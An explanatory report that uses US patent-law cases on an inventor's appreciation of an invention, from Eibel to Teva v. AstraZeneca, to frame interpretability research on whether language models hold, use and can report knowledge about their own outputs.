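# When does a model appreciate what it has produced?

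## What it means to appreciate something one has produced

In US patent law, inventors appreciate an invention if they recognize what they have made when they make it. Courts developed this idea in cases where chemists and engineers had made something valuable without noticing. The same problem now arises with AI, because a language model, a program trained to continue text, can write a correct proof or a useful chemical structure, and the output alone does not show whether anything in the system recognized that it was correct or useful.

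Suppose a system prints a thousand candidate molecules, each written as a string of characters that represent atoms and bonds. Number 612 is an important drug that no chemist has made yet. Nothing in the printout shows that the system recognises this. The list doesn't distinguish 612 from the other 999 molecules, and a program that printed every possible string of that length would have printed the drug too. But the system may hold information that it didn't print, and if asked to rank the candidates, it might put 612 near the top.

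"Know" is also too coarse a word here, because a maker can know at least five things about a product: authorship (I made this), identity (what it is), correctness (it is right, or it works), novelty (it is new) and importance (it matters). The distinction is useful because a maker can know some of these things without knowing the others. It is a working division made for this report, and neither courts nor the researchers who study models sort their evidence this way.

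If the system keeps a log, it can confirm that string 612 came from its own run without identifying the compound the string describes. A better system can parse the string, draw the rings and name the chemical class, but still cannot tell whether the compound does anything in a human body. With laboratory results showing that 612 blocks the target enzyme, it can tell that the molecule works, but not whether it is new, since another chemist may have patented the same compound in 1987. A database search could settle that. Even then, 612 might be recorded as one of forty new compounds that block the enzyme, with no indication that it is the only one a patient could safely take.

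The five also do not build on one another in order. If the same system were given the list a week later without the log, it might pick out 612 as the important entry but be unable to tell that it had produced the list.

In the modest sense used here, to know something is to hold information that can affect what one does or says. This definition does not depend on whether a model has experiences or is a legal person. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, held in *Thaler v. Vidal* that inventors must be human beings, as the legal scholar Seymore recounts in the *Washington University Law Review* (2025). Patent law is still useful here because its judges have had to decide for decades what evidence proves that a person recognized what they had made.

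### The patent terms

Lawyers traditionally divide inventing into two steps. Conception is the mental step, in which the inventor forms "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The definition comes from a 1929 decision and still appears in *Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)*, a chapter of the manual that the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) gives its examiners. Seymore remarks that conception is trivial for a dinner fork. For a chemical compound, courts also require the inventor to know the structure and have a workable way of making it. Someone who had written down the string for molecule 612 but had no way to synthesize it would not yet have conceived it.

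The other step is reduction to practice, which can be actual or constructive. Actual reduction to practice means making the thing, or carrying out the process, and establishing that it works for its intended purpose. Constructive reduction to practice means filing a patent application that describes the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, so someone can hold a patent on a device nobody has built.

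For most of the history of US patents, the dates of these steps decided who got the patent. When two parties claimed the same invention, the USPTO could declare an interference, which it defines as a contest over who invented it first. Each interference had a count, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Patent Interferences* (2014) defines as the office's description of the disputed subject matter. The count determined what evidence of dates the parties could present. To win on an actual reduction to practice, a party had to show something that met every element of the count.

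The first party to reduce the invention to practice normally won, unless another party had conceived it earlier and worked on it steadily. Suppose one chemist conceives a compound in January, a rival conceives it in March and has it working in April, and the first chemist has it working only in June. The first chemist still wins if they can prove steady effort from just before the rival's conception until June.

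Neither step counted until the maker recognized the invention, so a maker who recognized it a few days late could lose the right to a patent. In a hypothetical case from Seymore, a chemist makes a new material by accident on May 30, 2011. On June 1 a journal publishes a description of the same material. The chemist finishes analyzing the material and learns what it is on June 2, then files a patent application on June 30. The chemist made the material two days before the publication but still cannot get the patent, because conception could not come before June 2. Seymore regards this as a bias in the law against accidental discoveries.

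Congress made most of this irrelevant to newer inventions. The America Invents Act of 2011 changed the system from "first to invent" to "first inventor to file" (USPTO, Federal Register, 2013), and the new rule generally applies to applications filed since March 16, 2013. Under the USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for 35 U.S.C. 102 and 103*, the old law still applies to later applications whose claims all rely on a filing made before that date. Seymore expects the two systems to coexist until at least March 2034.

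### What researchers can read inside a model

A court trying to establish what an inventor recognized has notebooks, witnesses and the inventor's own testimony. A researcher studying a model has its output and a complete record of its computation, a kind of evidence no court has had.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers and revises it layer by layer. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. The largest model examined in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) has 64 layers, and each hidden state has 5,120 numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that each layer adds its own contribution to the list, and that part of this contribution carries over information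 from earlier tokens. The model uses the hidden state at the last layer to choose its next token.

Nobody can read 5,120 numbers by eye, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from hidden states. For the molecules, a researcher would collect the hidden states the model computed for several hundred compounds already known to work or to fail. The simplest probe calculates

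score = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h) and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until working compounds tend to score high and failures low. The test is then how well the probe does on compounds it has never met. Barez and colleagues recommend a further check: train a second probe on randomly assigned labels, and subtract its accuracy from the first. If little remains, the probe may have succeeded through its own flexibility and not because of anything in the model.

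Researchers often grade such scores by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Four molecules are enough to work it out. Two of them work, and the probe scores these 0.9 and 0.4. The two that fail get 0.6 and 0.2. Each working molecule can be paired with each failure, which makes four pairs:

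| Working molecule | Failing molecule | Right order? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC can make a system look better than it is when the thing sought is rare. For example, if 612 is the only drug among the thousand, about a hundred of the others still rank above it at an AUROC of 0.9.

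Latent knowledge is information that a model holds but does not state in its output, and getting a model to state it is a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) looked for such knowledge in mathematics, where models often invent solutions to unsolvable problems. The study gave seven models 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which the benchmark's makers had created by deleting a necessary fact or adding a contradiction. It used one probe to read whether a problem was solvable and another to read whether the model's text treated it as solvable. On Gemma 4 31B, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.814 and 0.884 respectively and relied on largely different directions in the hidden states. A mild hint that the problem might have no solution flipped only the second probe's reading in 34.6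 percent of cases and only the first's in 6.6 percent, so it affected what the model was going to say much more than what it apparently held. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the same hint moved the two readings about equally. The first probe also learned from the true labels, so it may partly have picked up by-products of the editing that made the problems unsolvable.

### Present, used and reportable

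Three claims are easily confused: that information is present in a system, that the system uses it, and that the system can report it. Each needs its own kind of evidence, so a good probe score alone doesn't show that the model knows.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a very small network in which some hidden units hold information but do not affect the output. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds k, and a third holds the full total. The output copies the total and multiplies the other two units by zero. A probe on the first unit will recover i + j perfectly, yet changing that unit's value would not change the output.

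Full-sized models do something similar. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, wrote prompts in which KEY1 equals "apple" and, after some filler text, KEY2 equals "banana", then added more filler and asked for KEY1. Small models often gave the wrong word. On trials where Qwen2.5-3B had picked a wrong candidate, a probe on its last layer still recovered the right one 74 percent of the time, against about 2 percent for guessing, so the information had often reached the last layer without determining the answer. With longer filler, the model got 0 of 400 questions right, but it got 399 of 400 right when the researchers restated the correct pairing close to the question.

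To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change or remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Probes can find information that a model doesn't use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both errors in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the objects' hidden states, but swapping those states between images did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the swap flipped the answer, although probes had found little there. For some philosophers, representation requires more than the presence of information but less than its use. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), a state represents something only if it carries information that the system is able to exploit. The paper treats a successful probe as evidence for both conditions, whereas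 Barez and colleagues accept it only as evidence that the information is present.

Reports raise a different problem because they can be true by luck or habit. A system that wrote "promising new compound" after each of its thousand entries would be right about number 612. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model only because it learned the phrase in training. Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if the model internally recognized the state before describing it.

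One remedy is to also ask the question when the right answer is no. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight models, asked them whether anything had changed, and mixed in sham runs with no alteration. A model that always answers yes doesn't distinguish real alterations from shams, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The pooled AUROC was 0.5007. Yet in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the alteration, a probe detected it with 95.8 and 75.0 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. A model trained to make this kind of report answered almost perfectly. The others lacked a way to carry information from the hidden state into their answers. Ferrara presents this as a finding about information flow, not consciousness.

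The gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model states can look larger than it is. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether user requests could be classified by the kind of outside help they called for, such as a search, a calculation or a booking. Probes on four models got the full classification right 92.5 to 94.8 percent of the time, and the models did much worse when asked to state it themselves. But the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models saw four examples in the prompt.

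Rubin and colleagues also caution against treating the presence of information in a model as knowledge. They disturbed a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked it which one. Early in training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1 percent. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1 and 89.6 percent. Even in an untrained network with random weights, a probe located the disturbance 37.2 percent of the time, against 11.3 percent with shuffled labels. An untrained network knows nothing, so a readable trace is not enough for knowledge. A failed report is not conclusive evidence that knowledge is absent either, because the finished model's score fell from 89.6 to 37.7 percent when the researchers introduced the disturbance at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

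## Court records of inventions made before anyone recognized them

As early as the nineteenth century, US courts were ruling on cases in which people had made something without recognizing it. In 1898 the Second Circuit held in *Wickelman v. A. B. Dick Co.*, a dispute over stencil paper, that an earlier accident does not destroy an invention's novelty if the operator did not recognize how the result came about and nobody learned the method from it. Later judges more often cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eibel Process Company v. Minnesota & Ontario Paper Company* (1923).

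William Eibel was the superintendent of a paper mill in Rhinelander, Wisconsin. Newsprint machines of the time poured watery pulp onto a moving wire screen, where it drained into a sheet. At speeds much above 500 feet a minute, the paper came out defective. Eibel concluded that the screen was moving faster than the pulp at the point where the sheet formed, which caused ripples. He solved this by raising the starting end of the screen from two or three inches to twelve, so that the pulp ran downhill and kept up. Eibel applied for a patent in August 1906, and within a year or two all the fast machines in the trade had the steeper tilt.

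The paper company that Eibel's firm sued pointed to older machines by Barrett and Horne, which already tilted the screen by up to three inches to control drainage. The company argued that this slope must also have brought the pulp up to speed, whether or not Barrett and Horne noticed. Chief Justice Taft answered that there was no evidence that this had ever happened. Even if it had, under unusual conditions, "accidental results, not intended and not appreciated, do not constitute anticipation". Anticipation is the patent term for an earlier thing that defeats a claim to novelty. The sentence that made the case famous was therefore a fallback argument, since no such accident had been proven.

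### Heard's catalyst and Langer's photographs

The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, which heard appeals from the Patent Office before the Federal Circuit replaced it, decided *Heard v. Burton* in 1964. Llewellyn Heard worked at Standard Oil of Indiana on catalysts for turning low-octane naphtha into high-octane gasoline. The usual catalyst was platinum on gamma-alumina, a form of aluminum oxide. In 1949, while following a known recipe, Heard accidentally made a batch described as "ammonia aged". It worked well, so in 1950 he made more, and a report called that catalyst "one of the most active reforming catalysts prepared to date". After several runs, the 1949 catalyst went into a locked cage with spent catalysts.

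The batch apparently contained eta-alumina, a different crystal form first named in a July 1950 article. Only an x-ray diffraction pattern could identify it. On April 23, 1952, Burton and three colleagues filed a patent application on gasoline reforming with platinum on eta-alumina. Two years later, researchers at Standard began to suspect that the material in the cage contained eta-alumina, took out a sample and confirmed it by x-ray. Tests in 1961 found eta-alumina in the 1950 catalyst too. Heard had died in 1957. Standard, acting for him, argued that he had invented the process first and had lacked only the name "eta-alumina".

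The court agreed that the name didn't matter, but Standard lost because Heard had not recognized that the catalyst "contained any different form of alumina at all". To have had the invention in 1950, Heard needed to know that the catalyst had a better carrier than gamma-alumina, that this carrier contained a different crystal form, and that the different form caused the improvement. Heard knew who had made the catalyst (authorship) and that it worked (correctness), but not what it was (identity).

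Standard had some excuse, since one of its witnesses said that the x-ray procedures of 1949 to 1951 were not suited to detecting eta-alumina. The Patent Office board replied that someone could have run the analysis at any time before Burton filed. The court also refused to let Standard use the tests of 1954 and 1961 to supply afterward the recognition that Heard had lacked. Lawyers call such backdating *nunc pro tunc* ("now for then").

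In *Langer v. Kaufman* (1972), summarized in the Federal Circuit's *Invitrogen Corporation v. Clontech Laboratories, Inc.* (2005), the inventor had the right data. Langer's catalyst contained a new crystal form of titanium trichloride, and Langer had photographed its x-ray patterns two years before the critical date, the date an inventor has to beat. About eleven years after that date, a co-inventor went through the photographs and found evidence of the new form. Langer lost because nothing showed that anyone had looked at the photographs and understood them before the critical date.

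The photographs were like information that a probe can read but a model does not use, because they had not affected what anyone in the laboratory believed.

### Two forms of ampicillin

In *Silvestri v. Grant* (1974), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals ruled for the inventors, so this case best shows what proof was enough. It concerned the antibiotic ampicillin, whose known form contained 2.5 to 10 percent water by weight, did not keep well and cost too much to make. The count defined the disputed invention as a new crystalline form with almost no chemically bound water and a much longer shelf life.

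Norman Grant and Harvey Alburn had applied for a patent on the substance on December 26, 1962, and received it in August 1964. A lawyer for the drug company Bristol-Myers saw the patent and asked whether anyone at Bristol had made the same substance. Someone had made it early in 1962, using a process that Herbert Silvestri and David Johnson had developed. The lawyer gathered the production data, an infrared curve and stability results, and Silvestri and Johnson filed their own application in November 1964.

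The Patent Office board thought Grant's patent had prompted the whole claim, and it saw no evidence that anyone at Bristol had recognized the new form before Grant filed. Since Silvestri and Johnson had applied only after Grant's patent came out, they had to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt.

The court first asked whether Bristol had made the new form in 1962. Eight lots from its pilot plant contained between 0.3 and 1.8 percent water. The test could not distinguish chemically bound water from stray moisture, but the total was so low that this did not matter. Bristol had also recorded an infrared spectrum of each lot, a pattern of absorbed light that can distinguish one crystal form from another. Joseph Bomstein, Bristol's infrared expert, testified that all eight spectra were essentially the same as the one in Silvestri's application. Nobody disputed that the spectrum in Silvestri's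 application matched Grant's.

The board had objected that Bomstein's testimony came after Grant's patent. The court replied that this would matter if Silvestri were using the testimony to show what people had appreciated in 1962. It accepted the testimony because Silvestri was using it only to show what Bristol had made. An expert can identify the crystal in a 1962 sample years later, but that identification is no evidence of what anyone thought in 1962.

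The harder question was whether anyone had recognized the new form at the time. Johnson testified that he and Silvestri had recognized it from the infrared and water tests, he thought in April 1962. But his April 2 memorandum summarizing the process did not mention a different product, so the court looked for confirmation in the laboratory's files.

On April 7 an analyst, David Hull, had compared the spectrum of lot 57 with a reference spectrum. His entry in the infrared log described a "different" crystal form of P50, Bristol's code name for ampicillin of any kind. In a notebook he wrote "2nd crystalline form, bands much sharper than normal P50". Later that spring, by May 29, Bomstein, the director of quality control, wrote on the card for lot 71 that it looked different crystallographically from most other P50. He added two possible explanations, each with a question mark: a second crystal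 form, or a less crystalline sample. Bomstein's 1962 conclusions helped to prove recognition, while the comparison of spectra he made for the lawsuit proved only what the lots were.

By July the question marks were gone. Bomstein told another analyst that ampicillin came in two forms and gave the analyst samples of lots 106 and 107 to identify. The analyst's notebook entry for July 5 reads "All confirm Form two of P50", and the cards for both lots are marked "Form II". Around the same time, the director of product development sent Johnson a memo pointing out that the nearly water-free lots, including 57 and 71, were keeping well.

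Finally, on November 5, 1962, Bristol asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the regulations it needed to market a new form of ampicillin. It enclosed a specification that matched the disputed form and certificates of analysis for individual lots, including one of the eight. Grant objected that Bristol had wanted approval for another form, a trihydrate. The Bristol official who made the request testified that the company had first asked for the water-free form and switched later, when the trihydrate turned out to have advantages. The court found that the request removed any remaining doubt and held that Bristol had reduced the invention to practice by November 5 at the latest, seven weeks before Grant filed.

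Colleagues of Silvestri and Johnson wrote all the entries the court quoted, and the court used them to confirm Johnson's account of what the two inventors had understood. The entries did not have to use the count's wording. The board had objected that low water readings did not show that anyone recognized a lack of *chemically bound* water. The court answered, following *Heard*, that the count was only one way to define the substance, and that Bristol could recognize it by its spectrum and low water content. The laboratory notes show that analysts could distinguish Form II from the ampicillin they were used to. They do not record whether another company had already made it.

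The court demanded much less proof that the new form worked. It thought this was obvious, since there was no reason to expect a different crystal structure or water content to change how the drug acted. It added that Bristol had tested some lots on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a harmful bacterium, and the drug had killed it. Bristol had run those tests to check shelf life, but the court was willing to infer from them that the drug was useful.

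Judge Miller agreed with the result but thought the notes were ambiguous. Bristol also had a Form III, so describing a sample as "different" or "second" distinguished it from Form I without showing which of the other two forms it was. Miller resolved this with a spectrum marked "Form III" from a lot that received its number on November 23, 1962. Miller concluded that Bristol had recognized Form III before Grant's filing date, and that nobody could have recognized a third form without having recognized a second. This argument is persuasive, though it relies on the label dating from those last weeks of 1962. The Federal Circuit later reasoned that if Silvestri could meet such a high standard with ambiguous records, appreciation does not require unassailable proof.

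### Why the inventor's word was not enough

Johnson's testimony was direct evidence of what the inventors believed, but one could doubt it without showing that Johnson was lying. By the time an inventor testifies, the inventor has learned what the old samples contained, and a patent may depend on the answer. The Federal Circuit requires objective evidence to back up an inventor's account because the explanation may have been made up after the fact.

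In *Eibel*, the Supreme Court had seen witnesses remember higher figures than the written records showed. Several first swore that machines before 1906 had tilted the screen by four, five or even six inches, but on cross-examination the contracts and specifications showed no more than three. The president of one machinery company testified that on a visit in 1904 he had counted a speed of 552 feet a minute, with satisfactory paper. The mill's monthly records, which began the following January, showed a maximum of 518 and an average below 500. Another manufacturer, one of the most enthusiastic witnesses about early speeds, had written in a diary after seeing a machine in October 1904, "Grand Sight—475 feet."

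Taft did not accuse these people of dishonesty, but wrote of "the ease with which honest witnesses can convince themselves" after many years that they once had the idea behind a valuable patent. A solution looks obvious once you know it, and it is then easy to remember having seen it earlier.

However, a document's age alone did not make it reliable. The company president also had a letter and an advertisement from the time that supported the higher speed, but the Court still preferred the production figures. An advertisement is meant to impress buyers. Taft also gave special weight to facts that witnesses mentioned while answering questions about something else, because they were not thinking about how those facts would affect the case. Hull's log entry has the same advantage, because Hull wrote it while checking a batch of ampicillin in April 1962, eight months before Grant filed.

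The USPTO examiners' manual now states the rule of these cases in a heading of *2138.04 "Conception"* (2019). Inventors must recognize and appreciate the invention at the time they make it, though they need not think it is patentable.

### The Columbia mutants

*Invitrogen* raised the problem of an inventor who suspects the truth before being able to demonstrate it. The case was about reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that builds DNA from an RNA template. The natural enzyme also destroys the template, an effect called RNase H activity. An enzyme that copied the template without destroying it would let scientists reuse it. Invitrogen, a biotechnology company, made such an enzyme on January 27, 1987, and patented it. When it sued a competitor, Clontech, for infringement, Clontech replied that two Columbia University researchers, Stephen Goff and Naoko Tanese, had invented the enzyme first.

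In 1984 Tanese made about 100 random mutants of a mouse virus's gene for the enzyme. Two of them, H7 and H8, produced enzymes that could copy RNA but not destroy it. The researchers could not tell, because they had produced the enzymes in *E. coli* bacteria, whose own RNA-destroying enzyme, RNase H, masked the result. Goff thought purifying each mutant enzyme before testing it would take too long with so many, so they developed a new test. Goff sequenced H7 and H8 in 1986. The new test was ready in March 1987, and by March 7, less than six weeks after Invitrogen's date, it had established that both lacked RNase H activity.

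The trial court dated Columbia's conception to December 1984, when the mutants already existed, or at the latest to January 1986, when Goff sequenced them. The Federal Circuit vacated the resulting judgment against 221 of Invitrogen's patent claims. Courts had already accepted, in *Amgen v. Chugai* and other cases, that conception sometimes has to wait for an experiment. No evidence showed that a gene sequence could have revealed the enzyme's properties in 1986. Scientists did not yet know whether an enzyme could lose one activity and keep the other. Goff had not been trying to make such an enzyme, since the laboratory was studying how mutations affected the virus. Asked when the decision to make one came, Goff recalled believing that the laboratory had such mutants, but added, "I didn't know how to characterize them."

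The court said earlier cases require "some connection between the physical result (the invention) and the belief". The inventor must have believed at the time that the thing had the feature in question. There must also be test results that would have shown this feature to a skilled person at the time, and evidence that the inventor had considered and understood them. If Goff had picked out H7 in 1984 on a hunch, the mutant would have existed and the belief would have been true, but no test result would have connected them. Langer had good results, but there was no sign that anyone had formed a belief from them.

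Goff's position was somewhere in between. The failed tests had given "hints" that RNase H was working badly in some mutants, and Goff dated the suspicion about H8 to "the end of '86 or something". This ruled out both of the trial court's dates, but it might still have been before January 27, 1987. Invitrogen argued that Goff could not have appreciated the invention because Goff had wanted better data before publishing. The Federal Circuit disagreed, reasoning that scientists may have many reasons to wait before publishing and that a rule based on their readiness to publish would encourage them to rush.

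Clontech still needed records to support the suspicion, and the ones it had were hard to interpret. A notebook entry from December 1984 mentioned H7 and H8, but Goff testified that it concerned cell culture and had nothing to do with RNase H. In January 1987 a colleague, Monica Roth, recorded adding RNase H to batches containing H7. She wrote down only the procedure, unlike Hull, who had written down a conclusion about a crystal. Clontech's lawyers argued that Roth would only have added RNase H if H7 had none of its own. That is a reasonable guess, but no expert explained the entries, and Goff testified that Roth was testing for a different property.

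The Federal Circuit did not decide when Goff had appreciated the enzyme. It sent the case back, leaving that question for a jury.

### Which proof counted most

No court has ranked these kinds of proof, but the weight judges gave them suggests an order, from strongest to weakest:

1. An outside step that would make no sense without the recognition. Bristol's request to the FDA described the new form, included analyses of real lots and had a definite date. A company would hardly ask to sell a form of a drug that it did not know it had.

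2. Records of people using the distinction on new samples. When the analyst assigned lots 106 and 107 to Form II, the second form was no longer just a possible explanation for one odd spectrum.

3. A written interpretation from the time of the test. Hull's "2nd crystalline form" counts because it states what the result meant, and Hull had no patent dispute in mind. First impressions can be tentative, though, as the question marks on the card for lot 71 show.

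4. An internal message about a useful property. The stability memorandum connected low water content with good shelf life, and it went to one of the inventors. It is better evidence that the product worked than that anyone had identified a new crystal.

5. The inventor's testimony. It can explain what the inventor understood from the records and when, but courts want independent support for it because hindsight and self-interest can change what people remember.

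6. Later analysis of old samples or data. This can prove what someone made, even beyond a reasonable doubt, but it cannot prove that the maker recognized it at the time.

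## What an inventor need not know

The court required Bristol's chemists to recognize a second crystal form of ampicillin, but not to know that nobody else had made it. In several other cases, the losing side argued that an inventor needed to know more, and the courts mostly disagreed.

### Moffett's 69 compounds

In the late 1950s the drug company Upjohn and the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble were looking for a better antiperspirant. Upjohn had a stock of anticholinergics, drugs that block certain nerve signals, including the signal to sweat. Procter & Gamble found that one of them, Pamine, worked at a concentration of 0.1 percent, and in 1959 the companies agreed to look for others that were stronger or had fewer side effects.

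Robert Moffett, Upjohn's expert, picked 69 compounds from more than 500. A colleague cut the list to 60, partly because some were in short supply, and Upjohn sent samples to Procter & Gamble, where Francis MacMillan directed the company's standard tests. Of the 60 compounds, 43 did little or nothing and only two were highly active. A compound called U-5008 was outstanding, and worked at concentrations as low as 0.01 percent. Nothing had suggested this beforehand, and an Upjohn consultant who tested it in a 5 percent solution in 1957 had reported poor results.

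Moffett and MacMillan each applied for a patent on controlling sweat with small amounts of such compounds. MacMillan argued that Moffett had not appreciated the invention, because he had merely pulled 69 chemicals off a shelf without knowing that U-5008 would stand out. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals disagreed in *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970). It held that a person who conceives an invention need not know its unexpected properties, "nor even that the conceived subject matter is new", though those facts can decide whether the invention deserves a patent. The court described appreciation as merely a requirement that someone who produces an invention unintentionally recognize it.

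Moffett had thought of each compound specifically, knew that a method of making it was available, and had a use for it in mind, which amounts to knowing its identity. Moffett did not have to know that U-5008 was new or important, or even that it would work. The last point has limits because the dispute was about whose idea the compound was, and the court treated such disputes separately from the rule that conception in some unpredictable fields has to wait for a successful experiment.

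Moffett's list looks a little like the printout of a thousand molecules, with many failures and one excellent entry. The court thought it didn't matter that Moffett had the ideas at nearly the same time or that many of them failed. It reasoned that if Moffett had reported the compounds one by one, nobody would have had trouble seeing 69 separate conceptions.

So the failure rate does not explain why the outcome was different for Columbia's mutants. Tanese had made them at random, and in *Invitrogen* the Federal Circuit treated the two useful ones as accidental duplication. Moffett could have said what U-5008 was and what it might be for before any test, whereas in 1984 Goff could say neither about H7.

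When someone chooses candidates individually, the conception can come before the test, which then only shows which ideas were good. But if a process generates candidates blindly, somebody has to recognize the good one afterwards from a result. A program that prints every possible string of a given length is in Tanese's position with respect to molecule 612. A chemist who picks 60 compounds from the printout to try against a particular enzyme is closer to Moffett, provided the chemist knows how to make them.

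This distinction is easier to evade than it looks. The court said that Moffett's "reasons or lack of reasons" for including U-5008 did not matter, so a chemist could apparently have chosen it at random. A program could also easily print a proposed use beside every string without anyone having considered any of the compounds. The judges had no reason to think about such lists in 1970. They were considering an expert who had gone through 500 compounds and kept 69, and their reasoning is most convincing if it depended on the expert having chosen each one individually.

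### Foam from a licensed patent

Unlike Moffett, who meant to propose something, Astro-Valcour, a maker of plastic foam, thought it was copying. In 1983 it began looking for a substitute for the ozone-damaging gases then used to expand plastic into foam, and an employee, Fred Collins, came across a Japanese company's patent. On March 3, 1984, Astro-Valcour followed the patent's instructions in a laboratory in Glens Falls, New York, with isobutane as the gas. It made more foam on August 22, and both times it also used an additive that keeps the foam stable.

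Chung Park, a scientist at Dow, thought of the same combination in late August and had it working in mid-September. Dow patented it, and the USPTO later re-examined one of the patents against the Japanese patent and concluded that Park's foam was still patentable. Astro-Valcour had therefore been the first to make something new, though it believed it was using someone else's old technology.

Dow argued in court that nobody at Astro-Valcour could be an inventor because nobody there thought they had invented anything. One employee had said that "it never occurred to us to take a patent" on something the company already licensed. The Federal Circuit held in *The Dow Chemical Company v. Astro-Valcour, Inc.* (2001) that this did not matter. The staff knew which ingredients they had used and could see that the foam was good, and the law did not require them to know that they had made a patentable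 invention.

*Dow* is weaker authority for the point that an inventor need not know an invention's importance, because the court found that the employees did see the foam's significance. Witnesses remembered being "surprised" and "elated". The company bought its license eleven days after the first test. Five days after the August run, Collins wrote to the Japanese company that he expected an advantage over the rest of the industry. *MacMillan* is the better case to cite for an inventor who did not know how good the product was.

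The decision also left unclear how much of the idea had to be Astro-Valcour's own. The Federal Circuit returned to this in *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010). Russian engineers working under contract for Honeywell had developed a process for making a refrigerator-insulation chemical and sent Honeywell a report. Honeywell repeated the process in the United States before Solvay's priority date. Honeywell knew exactly what it was making and that the process worked, but the court held that the company was not an inventor because the idea had not originated with it. Otherwise anyone who followed another inventor's instructions would become an inventor.

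*First Invented in a Foreign Country and Later Invented Again in This Country* (2010), a commentary in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, called the two cases "eerily similar" on this point and complained that the court had not said how much inventing was enough. The court distinguished them on the ground that Astro-Valcour had followed the Japanese patent and then improved on it. The USPTO's conclusion that Park's foam was patentable over that patent gives this some support, since it suggests that Astro-Valcour's version contained something the patent did not. Honeywell, by contrast, accepted that the Russians had already carried out the whole process. Authorship therefore depends on whether a company actually originated something, whatever it believes. A company that wrongly thought it had originated an idea would gain nothing, while Astro-Valcour's employees counted as inventors even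 though they credited the Japanese.

### A tablet that dissolves in two stages

If an inventor must know the identity of what they have made, the next question is how precisely they must know it. Henkel and Procter & Gamble had both developed dishwasher tablets with a compressed outer part and a filling that hardened inside it. The compressed part had to dissolve faster than the filling, so that different ingredients would enter the wash at different times.

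In 1997 a Henkel technician, Thomas Schliwka, put such tablets in a dishwasher and weighed them at intervals. During the prewash, the compressed part of one tablet lost about 8 of its 29 grams. He wrote in a notebook that the filling did not dissolve.

The Patent Office board ruled against Henkel because Schliwka had only made a visual observation and had not measured how fast either part dissolved. Neither Schliwka nor the supervising inventor, Thomas Holderbaum, had testified that they understood the figures in 1997 as showing a faster rate. In *Henkel Corp. v. Procter & Gamble* (2007), the Federal Circuit called this a legal error. The count required only that one rate be greater than the other, so Henkel did not need numbers and could rely on the observation that one part dissolved while the other remained.

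Schliwka was not one of the inventors, so Holderbaum also had to learn of the observation. The court found that Holderbaum had, because the two conferred almost daily. Another employee, Marica Nejtek, had run separate tests, and her supervisor testified to reporting them to a meeting of the inventors by May 1997. None of the declarations described a particular conversation in which Holderbaum learned that the outer part dissolved faster, and the court did not require them to.

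The judges were lenient partly because the result was unlikely to be an accident. Henkel had set out to make a tablet with this structure and had made one. Under *MacMillan*, appreciation would then seem irrelevant, yet the Federal Circuit still checked that Henkel had noticed the difference. The two cases can be reconciled because *MacMillan* concerned having the idea, while *Henkel* concerned establishing that a real tablet met the count. In *Henkel*, the inventors' intention made recognition easier to prove, but recognition was still required.

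Henkel did not get the patent, because the board then found that Procter & Gamble had an earlier tablet and had appreciated that it worked. The Federal Circuit affirmed in 2009, though it considered the case "a very close call", according to the patent-law site Filewrapper (*Board's determination of priority, while "very close call," supported by substantial evidence*, 2009).

### The wrong stabilizer

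AstraZeneca's cholesterol drug Crestor is a statin, a type of drug that breaks down easily and needs a stabilizer. In 1999 a team led by Richard Creekmore settled on a tablet that contained a calcium phosphate to stabilize the drug and crospovidone to make the tablet fall apart once swallowed. AstraZeneca made a batch of 10,000 tablets in the middle of that year, and its studies showed an acceptable shelf life.

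That December, researchers at Teva made a tablet of another statin with crospovidone and no conventional stabilizer, and found it exceptionally stable. Teva patented statin formulations in which crospovidone or a related compound was the only effective stabilizer, then sued AstraZeneca over Crestor. AstraZeneca replied that if Crestor infringed the patent, AstraZeneca had made the invention first. It conceded, for this argument only, that Crestor fell within Teva's claims.

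Teva answered, correctly, that AstraZeneca had never appreciated what the crospovidone did. According to the Pennsylvania district court's opinion in *Teva v. AstraZeneca* (2010), Creekmore disputed that crospovidone stabilized the drug at all. AstraZeneca won anyway, and the Federal Circuit affirmed in *Teva Pharmaceutical Industries Ltd. v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP* (2011). AstraZeneca had to know that the drug was stable and what it contained, but not which component made it stable.

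AstraZeneca also did not have to think of the drug in the words Teva later used. The court cited an earlier case, *Mycogen v. Monsanto*, in which Monsanto's scientists had described their changes to a gene in terms of nucleotides, the single units of DNA, while the patent referred to codons, which are groups of three nucleotides. The scientists had still appreciated the invention.

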